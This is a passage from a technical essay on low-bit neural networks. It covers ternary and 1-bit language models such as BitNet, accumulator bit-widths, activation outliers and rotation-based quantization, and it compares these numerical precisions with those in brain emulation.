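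For normally distributed weights, this rule sets about 31% of them to zero and raises the cosine with the original weights from 0.80 to 0.89. In the example, the cosine rises from 0.83 to 0.93. A higher cosine doesn't guarantee a more accurate sum for every input. With the inputs 1, 0.5, 2 and −1, the original weights give a sum of 1.465, the binary weights 1.645 and the ternary weights only 0.705. The largest input happens to have a ternary weight of zero, and four terms are too few for such errors to cancel.

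The activations in BitNet b1.58 have 8 bits, so its weighted sums consist almost entirely of additions and subtractions of 8-bit integers. Ma and colleagues estimate that this cuts the energy for the arithmetic in those sums by a factor of 71 compared with 16-bit floating point. Memory use shrinks less, with their 3-billion-parameter model taking 2.22 gigabytes instead of 7.89, partly because some components stay at full precision.

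To measure the cost in quality, they trained pairs of models on the same 100 billion tokens, one ternary and one with 16-bit weights:

| Parameters | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, ternary | Average of seven tests, 16-bit (%) | Average of seven tests, ternary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | 49.7 | 50.2 |

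The gap closes as the models grow, and at 3 billion parameters the ternary model is slightly ahead. This is the best evidence that networks can use ternary weights with almost no loss of quality, since the two models in each pair have the same size and training data. However, the largest pair saw only about 33 tokens per parameter, far fewer than current models, and a network with little to store may not need much capacity in its weights. The researchers also built versions with up to 70 billion parameters but reported only speed, memory and energy for them, so the quality comparison ends at 3 billion parameters (3.9 billion if we include a ternary model that has no counterpart).

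### Two trillion tokens and more

Longer training has not clearly changed the pattern, but the comparisons are less controlled. A 3-billion-parameter BitNet trained on 2 trillion tokens averaged 74.3% on five tests, against 73.2% for StableLM-3B, a full-precision model trained on the same amount of text. Ma and colleagues followed StableLM-3B's data recipe but took that model's scores from its developers' report.

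In *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the largest model in this line. It has 2 billion parameters, and they trained it on 4 trillion tokens, about 2,000 per parameter. They compared it with five open models on 16 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and conversation.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Memory without embeddings (GB) | Average score |
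|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 4 | 0.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 | 2.6 | 55.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 | 3.2 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 9 | 2.0 | 44.9 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 2 | 1.4 | 43.7 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 1.1 | 4.8 | 42.1 |

(The embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers.) The ternary model looks very good as a product, since it nearly equals the best of the five with less than a sixth of the memory. The comparison is much less useful for measuring how ternary weights affect performance, because the models differ in size, training text and method. MiniCPM has about as many parameters as BitNet and scores 12 points lower, but that gap surely isn't due to BitNet's ternary weights. A 16-bit version of BitNet trained on the same 4 trillion tokens would settle the question, but the report doesn't include one.

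The average also obscures differences between tests. BitNet scored higher than Qwen2.5 on school mathematics (58.4 against 56.8) and on WinoGrande, a test of common sense (71.9 against 62.8). It scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53.2 against 60.3), on competition mathematics (43.4 against 53.0) and on programming (38.4 against 50.6). Ternary weights may hurt knowledge more than common sense, but the difference could equally come from Qwen2.5's training on 18 trillion tokens.

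Ma and colleagues also tested two larger models that other developers had converted to ternary weights after ordinary training. On 11 tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 49.8% and a 7-billion-parameter Falcon 50.8%, while the 2-billion-parameter BitNet averaged 60.7%. The training data differ here too, but the smaller model's lead of about 10 points fits the view that ternary weights work much better when a network is trained with them from the start.

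Other groups have trained ternary language models from scratch. As Veldanda (2026) notes in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, the Spectra project included models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and its follow-up found that ternary models gain more from extra training data than from extra parameters.

### When the comparison decides the result

A small ternary model did far worse than BitNet. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) trained a ternary model with 132 million parameters and a 32-bit version of it on simple children's stories. On stories not used in training, the ternary model's perplexity was 58.4 and the 32-bit version's was 28.3.

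The TernaryLM paper presents the ternary model's smaller gap between performance on training text and on new text as a benefit. The 32-bit model had a perplexity of 8.1 on its training text, so it had memorized much of it, while the ternary model scored 55.7 on its training text and about the same on new text. But the ternary model closed the gap by doing badly on both, and the 32-bit model still predicts new stories far better. The paper also claims that TernaryLM beats a model with 33 million parameters, which had a perplexity of 62.4, "despite 4× fewer parameters", but TernaryLM has four times as many.

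Several differences might explain why TernaryLM lost so much more than BitNet's 700-million-parameter model, whose perplexity was only 4% above its twin's. TernaryLM is smaller, uses a different rounding rule and was trained on only 13 million tokens. The learning rate, the size of the correction at each training step, may also have suited TernaryLM better than its twin, or the reverse. No experiment has separated these causes.

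Veldanda examined another claim of this kind, about a much smaller model. The developers of Atome-LM, a ternary network with a new design and 60,000 parameters, had reported a perplexity of 6.31, against 8.12 for a full-precision transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same size. Veldanda reran the comparison with three runs per setting and five transformers of nearly equal size, ranging from one wide layer to six narrow ones. The results are average losses per byte of text, where lower is better.

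After 16 million bytes of training, the ternary Atome network had a loss of 3.29. That was 16% worse than the best full-precision transformer of its size (2.84) and 5% better than the worst (3.48), although the 5% is within the noise between runs. After 130 million bytes, its loss was 1.99, clearly better than the 2.14 of the best transformer tested at that length. But a full-precision version of the Atome design, which the original developers had never trained, reached 1.67.

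Ternary weights therefore made this network about 20% worse. It still beat a full-precision rival of the same size because its new design more than made up for the coarse weights. Without the twin, the comparison with that rival might have suggested that coarse weights did no harm.

The increase in loss also varied with the network's design. After the longer training, ternary weights raised the loss by 5.3% in the single-layer transformer and by 28.1% in a network that carries a running state from one byte to the next. That difference would matter for brains, which also carry their state forward in time, but Veldanda lists reasons not to rely on it. The transformers kept 11 to 22% of their parameters at full precision, while the other designs kept only about 2%. The ternary runs also used a learning rate chosen for full precision, and a follow-up suggested that ternary weights work better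 with a much higher one. The networks had only 60,000 parameters, so none of these percentages should be applied to large models.

### Equal memory

Storing each weight in fewer bits lets more weights fit in the same amount of memory. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *1-Bit Wonder* with three language models, each with about 7.8 gigabytes of weights. The models were trained with equivalent recipes, and the low-bit models used rounded weights for nearly all of their training. The 1-bit format uses one bit per weight to choose between two values fitted to the weights of each layer, plus a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, for a total of 1.25 bits per weight.

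| Test | 4 billion parameters, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 41.2 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Words or word parts generated per second | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

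The 1-bit model scored higher than the 16-bit model on all 12 tests that Maskey and colleagues ran, and higher than the 4-bit model on 9 of them. Most of the gain came from the step from 16 bits to 4, and the 4-bit and 1-bit models have similar scores. The 16-bit model is also a weak baseline, since guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions gives 25%.

The three models use the same amount of memory, but the 1-bit model requires the most FLOP per second. It has nearly eight times as many weights as the 16-bit model, so it performs roughly eight times as many operations for each word. It was also slower on the hardware used in the test.

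### Converting a large finished model

Bonsai 27B, a recent model from the company PrismML, has 27 billion weights that take 1.125 bits each. PrismML reports that it keeps 89.5% of the 16-bit model's average score on 15 tests, and that a ternary version keeps 95%. According to its model card, Bonsai 27B derives from Qwen3.6-27B, an existing open model, so it doesn't show that a network can learn with binary weights from scratch.

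For comparison, simple post-training quantization with AWQ kept 98% of Qwen3-14B's average score at 4 bits and 88% at 3 bits. The tests and models differ, but if PrismML's figures are correct, a converted network can keep about as much of its score at roughly 1 bit as ordinary rounding keeps at 3 bits. How relevant that is to copying a brain depends on how much retraining the conversion involved.

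### What "matches full precision" has meant

The low-bit networks in this table had to match quite different things:

| Low-bit network | Compared with | Same number of weights? | Same training data? | Same memory? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryConnect on CIFAR-10 | its twin | yes | yes | no | slightly better |
| ResNet-18 with binary weights | its twin | yes | yes | no | 8.5 points worse |
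| BitNet b1.58, 3 billion | its twin | yes | yes | no | about equal |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Qwen2.5 1.5B | no, more | no, less | no, far less | 1 point worse |
| TernaryLM | its twin | yes | yes | no | perplexity doubled |
| 1-bit model, 31 billion | 16-bit model, 4 billion | no, more | yes | yes | better on all 12 tests |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | the 16-bit model | yes | it starts from a trained model | no | keeps 89.5% of the score |

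For task matching, it is fair to compare networks at equal memory, since designers can make up for coarse weights by adding more of them. Builders of a functional emulation don't have that option, because the brain they copy fixes the number of neurons and synapses. Only comparisons at equal size apply to them, and those results range from no loss to a doubled perplexity, even for networks trained from the start to work with coarse weights.

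## Where does high precision remain inside a low-bit network?

A low-bit network keeps high precision almost everywhere except in its weights. A label such as "1-bit" or "1.58-bit" describes only the weights that the network multiplies by its activations. The activations usually have 8 bits, the sums of these products have more, and most other quantities have 16.

### One layer of a ternary language model

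BitNet b1.58 2B4T, the ternary model with 2 billion parameters, holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream for each token. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it.

1. Before the first layer, an embedding table supplies the token's starting list.
2. Normalization rescales the list so that its numbers have a standard typical size.
3. The model rounds the rescaled numbers to 8-bit integers, with one scale factor per token.
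4. Each unit adds or subtracts these integers according to its ternary weights and collects the total in an accumulator.
5. Two scale factors, one for the weights and one for the activations, turn the total back into an ordinary 16-bit number.
6. In attention, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, the model compares some of these results (called queries and keys) with each other. A function called softmax turns the comparison scores into proportions that add up to 1.
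7. After further weighted sums, the model adds the outcome to the residual stream.
8. After the last layer, an output layer scores every possible next token.

The weights from the earlier example, 0.9, −0.31, 0.05 and −0.62, have ternary values of 1, −1, 0 and −1 and a scale of 0.47. Scaling the inputs 1, 0.5, 2 and −1 so that the largest becomes 127, then rounding, gives 64, 32, 127 and −64. The accumulator computes 64 − 32 + 0 + 64 = 96. Multiplying 96 by the weight scale of 0.47 and the input scale of 2/127 gives 0.711, compared with 0.705 for unrounded inputs.

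The usual widths are as follows, though programs differ in the details:

| Quantity | Bits | How many the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.58 (2 in storage) | one per connection |
| Scale factor of the weights | 16 | one per table or row of weights |
| Activation entering a weighted sum | 8 | one per input |
| Accumulator | 16 to 32 | one per unit |
| Normalization | 16 or 32 | a few operations per number in the list |
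| Queries, keys and softmax | 16 or 32 | grows with the length of the text |
| Residual stream | 16 | one list per token |
| Embeddings and output layer | 16 | one list per word or word part in the vocabulary |

*TeLLMe v2* (2025), a chip design for BitNet models, uses low-bit integers for the weighted sums and 16-bit floating point for attention and for converting between formats.

The 16-bit parts of a low-bit network can take up more memory than the ternary weights. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, count 2.08 billion ternary weights in BitNet b1.58 2B4T. At 1.58 bits each, these would take up 0.4 gigabytes, the size Ma and colleagues report for the model without embeddings, but the software packs four weights into a byte, so they take up 0.52 gigabytes. The embedding table has 128,256 rows of 2,560 16-bit numbers and adds 0.66 gigabytes. The model therefore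 stores about 3.9 bits per parameter on average.

### Is all of this precision necessary?

Some parts of a low-bit network stay at high precision because they require little computation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *BitNet*, the binary forerunner of the ternary models, binarized only the large weight tables and kept the rest at what they call high precision, for example 8 bits. They left the residual stream and normalization alone because these add almost no computation, and they give a similar reason for attention. The embeddings and the output layer are the only parts they say need high precision, because a language model has to choose words from precise probabilities.

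Embeddings and output layers do not always need high precision. According to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, the 1-bit version of that model uses binary weights there too, so its 1.125 bits per weight is a true average over the language model's large weight tables. A conventional "2-bit" build of the same original model uses 2.8 bits per weight and scores 72.7, compared with 76.1 for the 1-bit version.

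Attention seems to be more sensitive to low precision. *Sable* (2026) describes a way to prove that a computer ran a language model correctly, which requires every step to use whole numbers. Its softmax produces 10-bit values. The all-integer model predicted the next token less accurately than models using the usual 8-bit schemes. Giving the queries and keys 12 bits recovered about 37% of the lost accuracy, while widening the result of one of the other weighted sums from 8 bits to 16 recovered about 3%. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from the 8-bit activations, since rounding activations reduces accuracy more than rounding weights does.

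The precision of scale factors can also matter, because scale factors determine which weights round to zero. Sahai and colleagues found that 0.8 to 1.8% of all weights in two families of ternary models had become zero because the export software used 16-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic, those weights would have been +1 or −1. In one of these families, Falcon-E, the extra zeros worsened text prediction in both base models but made no detectable difference in the two instruction-tuned ones.

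### How many bits does a sum of one-bit terms need?

If a fully binary unit has 10,000 inputs, its accumulator adds 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1. The total can be any even number from −10,000 to 10,000. That makes 10,001 possible values, or log2 10,001 ≈ 13.3 bits.

Most of these values almost never occur. If the terms are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each has a variance of 1, so the total has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. About 99.7% of totals then lie between −300 and 300. This range contains 301 even numbers, and roughly 8 bits are enough to distinguish them.

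Cutting the accumulator to 8 bits would still be risky, because the rare large totals may be the most informative. Dividing the total by 10,000 gives the cosine similarity between weights and inputs, so a total of 300 means a similarity of only 0.03. If a pattern the unit has learned to recognize produces a similarity of 0.2, the total is 2,000.

Hardware differs in how it handles a total that is too large for the accumulator. Some accumulators stay at their highest value, which preserves the information that the response was strong. Others wrap around, so that an 8-bit accumulator goes from 127 to −128. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) points out that this kind of overflow can flip the sign of a value and corrupt what later layers compute from it.

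With 8-bit activations the sums are larger. For 4,096 inputs and ternary weights, the sum could reach ±520,192 (4,096 × 127), which takes 20 bits. If the activations are normally distributed and unrelated to the weights, sums within three standard deviations of the mean need only about 13 bits.

Even very short sums can exceed 8 bits. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up ternary models on ordinary processors by looking up sums of two or three activations in a table. Three activations can add up to 381, so the exact version stores these sums in 16 bits. A faster version rounds them to 8 bits with a negligible loss in quality, so an accumulator can need a wide range without needing to keep every digit.

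### How narrow can an accumulator be?

Engineers want narrow accumulators because, when weights are coarse, adding up the products takes more power and chip area than multiplying. *A2Q+* (2024) cites measurements on a circuit that multiplies 3-bit by 1-bit numbers, where a 32-bit accumulator used nearly 75% of the power and 90% of the chip area. Reducing it to 8 bits cut the power to a quarter and the area to a fifth.

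Ma and colleagues claim that ternary weights reduce the energy for arithmetic by a factor of 71. That factor is the energy of one 16-bit multiplication plus one 16-bit addition (0.34 + 0.16 picojoules) divided by the energy of one 8-bit addition (0.007 picojoules). But the running total doesn't fit into 8 bits. If the energy of an addition grows in proportion to its width, using a 32-bit accumulator for the total would lower the saving to a factor of about 18.

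In *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators*, Blumenfeld, Hubara and Soudry (2024) simulated narrow floating-point accumulators, which can fail in three ways: overflow, when a total is too large for the format; underflow, when a term is too small for it; and swamping, when a term is too small compared with the running total to be added accurately. For example, with seven mantissa bits, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart, so an accumulator that counts by ones gets stuck at 256. Adding up short groups of terms first reduces swamping, and Blumenfeld and colleagues used groups of 16.

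They first put narrow accumulators into trained image classifiers without retraining them. The weights and activations stayed at full precision. Every narrow format below has five exponent bits, and the figures are percentages of ImageNet test images labelled correctly.

| Accumulator bits | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 69.8 | 76.1 |
| 16 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| 15 | 69.0 | 75.6 |
| 14 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
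| 13 | 57.1 | 64.9 |
| 12 | 20.5 | 19.5 |

The choice of format again made a large difference. At 12 bits, moving one bit from the exponent to the mantissa and adjusting the range raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 19.5% to 68.5%.

Retraining recovered nearly all of the remaining lost accuracy. After a few passes through the training images, ResNet-50 with 8-bit weights and activations reached 76.22% accuracy using a 12-bit accumulator and 76.25% using a 32-bit one. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 45.1% on MMLU using a 12-bit accumulator and 45.3% using the standard one.

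With an 8-bit accumulator, ordinary retraining failed even on handwritten digits, reaching 18% accuracy. A method that traces the effect of every addition, which takes more computation, raised this to 98.5%, almost the full-precision result. But with the same kind of method, a small language model trained to fill in missing words got only 42% of them right at most, compared with 51% at full precision.

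Another approach rules out overflow altogether. An accumulator with P bits can hold totals up to 2^(P−1) − 1. If no activation is larger than X, overflow is impossible as long as

Σ|wᵢ| ≤ (2^(P−1) − 1) / X.

*A2Q* (2023) introduced a training method that keeps the weights within such a limit. For a 16-bit accumulator and 8-bit activations, the limit is 32,767 / 127 ≈ 258, so a ternary unit can have at most 258 nonzero weights, however many inputs it has. As this limit would suggest, *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (2023), which described an earlier version of the method, found that the constraint produced many more zero weights.

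An emulation copies a finished network, so the results without retraining are the better guide. In those results, the image classifiers began to lose noticeable accuracy below about 15 bits. This figure may overstate the precision needed, because the simulated hardware cuts off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, so the errors accumulate in one direction.

### The membrane potential as an accumulator

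A neuron's membrane potential, or voltage, also combines many coarse inputs into a finer total. Each synapse's strength probably has a precision of only a few bits. The membrane potential has a resolution of 6 to 7 bits, or 64 to 128 levels, according to a figure credited to the neuroscientist Christof Koch (1999). If these levels span the 20 millivolts or so between a typical resting voltage and the threshold for a spike, each is 0.16 to 0.31 millivolts wide, about as much as one weak synaptic input changes the voltage.

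This figure measures something different from the 8 bits in the example with 10,000 terms, though the two look close. The 8 bits reflect how many values an exact sum usually takes. A membrane potential varies continuously, and its resolution depends on how far apart two voltages must be to be told apart despite the noise. Manwani, Steinmetz and Koch studied membrane noise because they thought noise ultimately limits how well neurons can transmit and process information. A digital accumulator has no such noise, and more digits always make its total more exact.

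The membrane also leaks, so an input's effect fades over roughly 20 milliseconds and a neuron never adds up all its inputs at once. At the rates Carlsmith assumes, a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives only 20 to 200 spikes in that time. A sum of 200 terms, each +1 or −1, can take 43 values within three standard deviations of its mean, or 5.4 bits. Real synapses differ in strength, so the true total is more finely graded. Timing also matters, since two inputs 5 milliseconds apart can produce a noticeably smaller peak than two that coincide.

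Because of the leak, a simulation may also need more bits than the neuron's own resolution implies. Suppose a program stores the voltage in 128 levels (7 bits) and updates it every 0.1 milliseconds. At each step it should remove 1/200 of the voltage's distance from rest. For any voltage less than 100 levels from rest, this is less than half a level, so rounding to the nearest level cancels the change and the voltage never decays, which is another case of swamping. About 7 more bits, for a total of 14, would solve the problem, and so would rounding up or down at random with the right probabilities.

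Finally, a neuron may have many accumulators instead of one. Inputs on the same branch of a dendrite, the tree of fibres that receives a neuron's signals, can have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Simple addition is often a fair approximation, especially near the cell body. Where it fails, a model has to track a separate voltage for each stretch of dendrite.

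The comparison with low-bit networks therefore supports combining coarse weights with a more precise sum, but it doesn't show how precise the sum has to be. An emulation would need a separate bit-width for each kind of variable, including synaptic weights, voltages, spike times and any chemical concentrations it tracks. Extra bits add little memory for variables that are few in number. One 32-bit voltage for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 0.3 terabytes, compared with 500 terabytes for the synaptic weights at 4 bits each. But if every neuron needs a thousand separate voltages, they take 340 terabytes, which coarser synaptic weights would not reduce.

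## Why do activations need more bits than weights?

Activations need more bits than weights mainly because a few of them are extremely large, and one large value makes the rounding step too coarse for the other values in its group. *SpinQuant* (2024) reports results for a language model with 70 billion parameters and weights rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ. The model averaged 71.6% on eight tests with 8-bit activations, but only 35.5%, which is close to guessing, with 4-bit activations.

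Weights are also easier to round because they stay fixed, so engineers can spend hours choosing scale factors and compensating for rounding errors. Activations change with every input, so the chip has to round them as it runs. It either computes a scale on the spot or uses one that engineers chose earlier from sample data. A scale chosen from samples clips any later activation that exceeds the sampled range.

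Suppose a token's activations in four channels (fixed positions in the list of activations) are 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 60. At 8 bits, the step between representable values is 60/127 ≈ 0.47, so the three small values round to 0.47, −0.47 and 0. At 4 bits, the step is 60/7 ≈ 8.6, and all three round to zero.

Giving each channel its own scale would solve this problem, but it doesn't fit the way chips compute weighted sums. Each unit adds up products from all channels, and the chip can add them as integers and rescale the total afterwards only if the products share a scale.

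### Outlier features

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) traced the failure of 8-bit rounding in large language models to a few such channels, which they called outlier features. A channel counted as an outlier feature if it had values of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. As models grew from 6 billion to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens rose from 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six channels.

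Setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by about 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues therefore multiplied the outlier channels in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits, then added the results. The perplexities were:

| Parameters | 32-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit, with outlier channels in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
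| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

With 8 bits throughout, the largest model did worse than one a fifth its size. But the smallest model also got much worse, so size can't be the whole explanation. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the spread of outliers against model size, it jumped suddenly near 6.7 billion parameters. When they plotted it against perplexity instead, outliers spread smoothly as models got better at predicting text, so 6.7 billion parameters is probably not a general threshold.

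### Massive activations

Some activations are far larger still. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 activations in a layer were this extreme. They occurred only in two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither channel was an outlier feature by the 2022 definition.

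Setting the four values to zero in one layer lowered the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their averages over 100 other texts gave an accuracy of 68.94%. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the input. They need a format with a wide range but hardly any resolution.

Massive activations act through attention. Softmax proportions always add up to 1, so an attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each layer) has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. Massive activations draw most of the attention to a few tokens that contribute nearly the same values whatever the text is, so the head in effect adds a constant. When Sun and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, with an explicit learned constant in each head, it performed as well as the ordinary version and formed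 no massive activations.

Even 16 bits can be too few if the format has a narrow range. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the limit of FP16, which is about 65,500. BF16 can represent such values because it has a wider range.

### Single weights that a model depends on

Much of a massive activation can come from a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero reduced the model's average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing 7,000 other weights, including some larger ones, reduced it only to 69.2%. Without that one weight, the massive activation shrank by 75%. Restoring the activation while leaving the weight at zero brought accuracy back to only about 50%, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

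Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test with the published positions of such weights in five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights and saw no effect. This second test doesn't establish their conclusion that some language models lack this weakness, because Yu and colleagues had found their weights by looking for spikes in the activations, not by size. The other models may have critical weights other than the two zeroed. The result does confirm that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

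Rounding the critical weight does much less harm than removing it. When Yu and colleagues made the weight somewhat larger, accuracy improved slightly. The main risks are a scale so coarse that the weight rounds to zero, and clipping that shrinks it. Brains constantly lose and form synapses, so it would be surprising if a brain depended this heavily on any single synapse.

### Moving the scale into the weights

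*SmoothQuant* (2022) makes activations easier to round by making weights harder to round:

1. Run sample text through the model and record the largest activation in each channel, max|x|.
2. Find the largest weight that multiplies this channel, max|w|.
3. Compute s = √(max|x| / max|w|).
4. Divide the channel's activations by s and multiply its weights by s.

Dividing an activation x by s and multiplying its weight w by s leaves their product unchanged, because (x/s) × (s × w) = x × w. The layer's activations can then share one quantization scale with less error.

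In the example, assume that the largest weight in every channel is 1 and that each of the four activations is the largest in the sample for its channel. The divisors are then 0.71, 0.55, 0.45 and 7.75, and the activations become 0.71, −0.55, 0.45 and 7.75. The 8-bit step falls from 0.47 to 0.061. After rounding and conversion back to the original scale, the three small values are 0.52, −0.30 and 0.19, compared with 0.47, −0.47 and 0 without the division.

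At 4 bits, however, the step is still 1.1, and two of the three small values round to zero. The weights in the last channel are also 7.75 times larger than before, which makes every unit's weights harder to round.

### Rotating the activations

A rotation mixes the channels, so that every new value contains a share of the outlier. *QuaRot* (2024) uses Hadamard matrices, which add and subtract all the values in different patterns. For four activations a, b, c and d, the new values are

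A normalized Hadamard transform turns four values a, b, c and d into (a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2.

The example becomes 30.2, −29.5, −30.0 and 30.3. The largest value has halved, so the 8-bit step falls to 0.24. Rounding these values and rotating them back gives 0.48, −0.24, 0.24 and 60.12.

The benefit of rotation grows with the number of channels. With 4,096 channels, rotation spreads an outlier of 60 across all of them, adding or subtracting only 60/√4,096 ≈ 0.94 in each. If the other activations have a typical size of 0.3, the largest rotated value is about 2 and the 4-bit step is about 0.3. The typical rounding error is then a little over a quarter of a typical activation, which is still large, but without the rotation nearly all activations would round to zero.

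The model can absorb most of this rotation in advance. *APEX4* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Move the learned scale factors of each normalization into the weights that follow it. What remains of normalization divides by the list's root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change.
2. Rotate the embedding table, so that the residual stream starts out rotated.
3. Adjust the weights that read from the residual stream to undo the rotation.
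4. Adjust the weights that write to the residual stream so that their results come out rotated.

Before rounding, the rotated model computes exactly what the original did. *SpinQuant* learns which rotation works best. With 4-bit activations, it averaged 71.0% on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.5% for GPTQ. Without the additional Hadamard rotations that the model performs as it runs, the average was 61.0%.

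Massive activations are harder to spread out. When a Hadamard rotation spreads a value of 2,622 across 4,096 channels, it still adds or subtracts 41 in each, far more than the ordinary activations. These amounts are equal in size, so they round accurately, while a random rotation divides the value unevenly. *DFRot* (2024) found that Hadamard rotations worked much better than random ones at 4 bits, but the difference disappeared when tokens with massive activations stayed in 16 bits.

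### Small groups and separate paths

Giving every 16 or 32 activations their own scale confines an outlier's effect to its group, as it does for weights. The chip has to do some extra arithmetic to rescale each group's partial sum before adding it to the rest, and the other values in the outlier's group are still rounded badly. *OCGQuant* (2026) examines this rounding problem in NVFP4 and finds that large values stay in the same few channels from token to token. A sample of text can therefore identify these channels in advance.

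*OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same regularity to collect the outlier channels and multiply them in a 16-bit branch, while the rest are multiplied in 4 bits. This is much like the 2022 method, but with half as many bits for ordinary values.

### How well 4-bit activations work now

With these remedies, large models can run on 4-bit activations with little loss in performance. *QuaRot* reports that LLaMA2-70B keeps 99% of its test performance at 4 bits, and that the LLaMA2 models lose nothing at 6 bits. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also loses little with 4-bit weights and activations in most of its experts. This is stronger evidence because the model is recent and was tested on long, difficult tasks.

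*OffQ* (2026) reports that even the best rotation methods are unreliable when weights, activations and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens all use 4 bits. *OCGQuant* found more extreme outliers in the Qwen3 models than in Llama 3, so a method that works for one family may not work for the other.

Ternary models have also moved toward activations with fewer bits. In *BitNet a4.8* (2024), the activations that enter the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer have 4 bits. The intermediate results inside these parts still have 8 bits, and the model drops many of them, according to *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (2025). Training begins with 8-bit activations and then switches to 4-bit ones. *BitNet v2* (2025) uses a Hadamard transformation to get native 4-bit activations.

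### Are outliers necessary?

Most of the evidence suggests that extreme outliers are a side effect of how people design and train transformers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with three changes to prevent outliers. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and grows when a few values are far from the rest. It was 0.04 in their model, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After 4-bit rounding, their model averaged 35.7% on ten tests, compared with 26.5% for a model trained with Adam, the usual optimizer. The changes increased the resources needed for training by only 2%.

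An optimizer is the rule that turns correction signals into changes to the weights. The optimizer Adam adjusts the size of each weight's correction separately, which can favour individual channels. Park and colleagues replaced it with Muon, which adjusts the corrections for a whole table of weights together. They also gave each normalization a single scale, so that it can't amplify one channel over the others. *HiFA4* (2026) traced a large outlier in Qwen3-8B to this kind of amplification, in which a learned normalization factor of about 34 multiplied a value of about 1.

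Penalizing extreme activations during training also helps. *TWEO* reports that this reduces the largest from over 10,000 to under 20. Rounding to 8 bits with one fixed scale per table then works, although engineers had considered it unusable for language models.

Some evidence points the other way. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites a proof that some computations, which respond only to a trigger, need attention to collect on an uninformative token. It also cites a change to softmax that stopped this concentration but left the massive activations in place. It seems likely that transformers need some way for an attention head to do nothing, but that this doesn't require numbers thousands of times larger than the rest. This is less certain for the largest models, since Park and colleagues' model is small by current standards.

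### Skewed quantities in the brain

Outliers in transformers are weak evidence about the brain. They depend on softmax, normalization and particular optimizers, and there is no good reason to expect them in neurons. A spike is all-or-nothing, so a simulation can transmit it as one bit, with no large value to round. Only a model that replaces spikes with firing rates needs more than one bit for each neuron's output.

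Most neurons fire rarely and a few fire much more often, and a neuron typically has many weak synapses and a few strong ones. Firing rates and synaptic strengths are both roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Their spread is far smaller than in a transformer with massive activations, but still large enough to make evenly spaced values wasteful.

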